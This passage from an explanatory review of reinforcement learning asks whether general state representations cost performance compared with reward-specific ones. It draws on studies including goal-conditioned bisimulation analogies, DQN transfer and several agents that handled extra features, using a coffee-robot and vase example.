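Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation. They tested only three games, with three training runs for each result, and the two algorithms differ in other ways. In the maze, symmetric states also had the same value, so DQN may have grouped states by value rather than by symmetry. Such a grouping could fail if a new reward gave the two sides different values.

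### Whether general representations cost more

A representation fitted to one reward discards information that the next reward may depend on, while a general one uses capacity on details that no task needs. The coffee robot, for example, has less to learn if its representation leaves out the vase, but then it cannot learn to avoid breaking the vase when a later reward penalizes that.

Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of this trade-off by learning two representations. One describes the change from a state s to a goal g, and ignores whatever doesn't affect how to make it. Dicing a carrot and dicing a radish can therefore have the same description. The other, ψ, describes single states, and training makes

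ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g)

where φ(s, g) is the description of the change. A robot could then receive pictures of a carrot before and after dicing, and do the same to a radish. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that ψ keeps enough information to learn an optimal policy for any reward that depends only on the state. The robot can thus treat the two vegetables alike when cutting them and still tell them apart if a later task requires it.

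No later training method can use information that a representation has discarded, but training on one reward does not always discard everything useful for other tasks. DQN, trained on the score of a single game, still retained information useful for another.

The evidence that generality harms performance is weaker. Jeen's general agent beat single-task agents that knew the reward on small but varied datasets, but lost to them on data recorded from a single task, where preparing for other tasks was of little use. Extra features harmed Bendib and colleagues' agents, but mostly when the agents trained on random tasks. Tu and colleagues' maze agent suffered much less from extra features once it had a better way of choosing its task vector. Much of the apparent harm from generality therefore came from poor training and task inference, which researchers can improve.

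That favours keeping more detail when a designer doesn't know what she will want next. However, the new rewards in these robot experiments mostly concerned speed, posture and position, which vary constantly in the recordings. A reward involving a vase that nobody touched during training would be a harder test, because the agent would have no experience of what breaks it.
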